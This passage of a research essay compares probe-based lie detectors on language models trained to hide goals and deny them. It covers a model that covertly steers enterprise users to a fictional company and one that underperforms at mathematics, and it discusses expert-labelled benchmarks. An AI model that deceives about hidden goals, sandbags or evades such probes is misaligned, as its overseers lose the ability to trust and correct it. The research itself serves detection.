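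Such checks are partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge. To prove that a model has a hidden belief, they have to detect it, so they can test detectors only on beliefs that some method can already detect.

The table compares the detectors' results on these models with their results on ordinary Qwen models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it labels honest, so guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians.

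| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's yes-or-no probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The 0.50 belongs to a classifier that doesn't use hidden states. The two probes fell to 0.52 and 0.65.

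Part of this fall comes from misplaced cutoffs. Cooney and colleagues set each cutoff to flag 1% of answers to everyday requests. If a probe caught 5% of the lies and flagged 1% of the honest answers, its balanced accuracy would be (0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52. But the probe on the model's answer still ranked most lies above most honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75.

Training doesn't explain all of the probes' poor results. Cooney and colleagues also gave untrained Qwen models the original prompts about the user's gender. The probe on the model's answer did little better on these models than on the trained ones, so it may never have suited this kind of lie. But the probe on "Did you lie?" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the prompts, which suggests that training did reduce its accuracy.

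Another language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained organisms. It did well partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies whose reasoning revealed the belief. Any detector has this kind of advantage when it uses the same evidence as the labels. A probe for adequacy trained and tested on a model's written verdicts would benefit in the same way.

### A different result on the same models

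Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), on seven of these model types and one of their own. They count a model as believing a claim if any of three conditions holds: the context contains clear evidence for the claim, such as a search result that states it; the model reliably affirms the claim once a researcher removes some pressure to deny it; or the model did well in training on text that it could predict only by taking the claim to be true.

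The hidden goals fall under the last of these. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had a particular goal, and compared its false denials with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The answers could look the same, because the same denial is honest unless the model has the goal. They removed the written reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and applied the probe to the reply. Its AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for the model that did badly at mathematics.

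Their own model provides a control. When the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, the model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. It never steered free users this way, so the same denial was true for them. The probe separated the enterprise denials from honest answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). It flagged only 2% of the free-user denials, so it wasn't just detecting that the question was about Bird Labs. But the AUROC for those denials was still 0.745, so something about them did resemble a lie.

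The mathematics result shows how hard it is to test a probe and a belief at the same time. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model didn't fully believe it had the hidden goal when they asked. When they first had it answer a mathematics problem in its usual way and kept that answer in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The rise fits both their explanation and the view that a model forms some judgments only when the context calls for them. But the earlier answer also supplied contextual evidence, which their probe had mostly learned from. If researchers explain a probe's failures by saying that the belief was absent, they need separate evidence that it was absent.

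They tried an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The mathematics model was also the hardest of the eight for the oracle, with an AUROC of 0.80. This supports the idea that the belief was weak, though it also suggests that the probe missed some of the available information. The probe had clearly missed information in the gender models too, since the oracle scored 0.98 and 0.99 on them.

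### Why the two studies differ

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the best one from Cooney and colleagues on similar control questions. Across the seven shared model types, the newer probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the older one. The newer probe was trained on 163,016 varied transcripts and combined hidden states from six layers and many tokens. The older probe was trained on answers about which country a city is in and used a single layer at a single token.

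When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on their own data, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The more complex design could therefore explain anywhere from a little under half of the difference to all of it. They haven't separated the effects of the training data, the exact models and the questions. The written reasoning, which revealed the goal, was still in the transcript for this comparison, but it can't explain most of the result, since the median across all eight models was still 0.91 without it.

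The choice of measure makes the studies' results look further apart than they are. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught a median of 40% of the lies at a cutoff that flagged at most 2% of honest answers. That is a balanced accuracy of about (0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69, close to the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues reported for their best probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also had an easier task, because they set the cutoff using the same honest answers they tested on.

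The probe had little advantage over the models' own output scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the models "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". This method's median AUROC was also 0.91, the same as the probe's. Much of the information was available without a probe, as it was with the small model that called every argument valid.

None of their criteria is easy to apply to a judgment about a safeguard. If a test report in the prompt states that a filter missed 8% of harmful requests, the model meets the first criterion for believing that figure, but it may not have concluded anything about whether the filter is adequate. Removing the pressure to approve the filter would help only if the remaining prompt were neutral. If researchers trained a model on documents stating that a particular filter is inadequate, they would have a reliable label, but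 the verdict would then be a stored fact.

### When experts supply the answer

Experts' opinions could serve as labels for contested judgments if the experts agreed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge AI safety research proposals. Nobody can independently establish which of two proposals is better, so the paper used agreement with experienced researchers as the standard.

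Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of others only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion. Those made up 65 of 353 preferences between proposals for the same question.

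The final benchmark kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and no proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. The filtering was sensible, but the remaining labels mainly cover pairs where one proposal seemed clearly better to a confident judge, and many safeguards that need a review will be harder to judge.

One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had too little time to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. More time might have produced more agreement. But in the discussions the researchers also disagreed about how well particular techniques would work, and more reading might not resolve that.

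The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Most of the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range expected from guessing, although those two were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Despite these results, the models could have had consistent opinions of the proposals that differed from the experts'. But some of the errors look like unstable verdicts. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A model might give a proposal a 60% chance of being better when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. A researcher who used the model's verdicts as labels would then record opposite judgments of the same pair.

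The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs written for the same question. In those cases, the models may have been judging a different quality from the one the researchers intended, as Haldar and colleagues' judges may have done with "fluency".

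### Labels for a verdict on a safeguard

None of these experiments probed a model's judgment of whether a safeguard was adequate. The closest were Jang and colleagues' probes for whether a chatbot's response was safe and the probes for security flaws in code. The labels for these probes came mainly from human raters or from records of code repairs.

A model organism might provide better labels if researchers taught it a standard instead of a verdict. For example, they could train a model on documents stating that a homework chatbot's filter is adequate if it stops at least 95% of harmful requests, and inadequate otherwise. They could then describe filters that didn't appear in the training documents, so the model would have to compare each one with the standard. To check whether the model had accepted the standard, they could have it plan launches without mentioning adequacy, much as Cooney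 and colleagues used French translations.

A second copy of the model, trained on a standard of 99%, would make the test more informative. The two copies should disagree about whether a filter that stops 97% of harmful requests is adequate, even though they read the same description. A probe that detected only the filter's strength would give similar readings in both copies, while a probe of the model's own judgment should read "adequate" in one and "inadequate" in the other.
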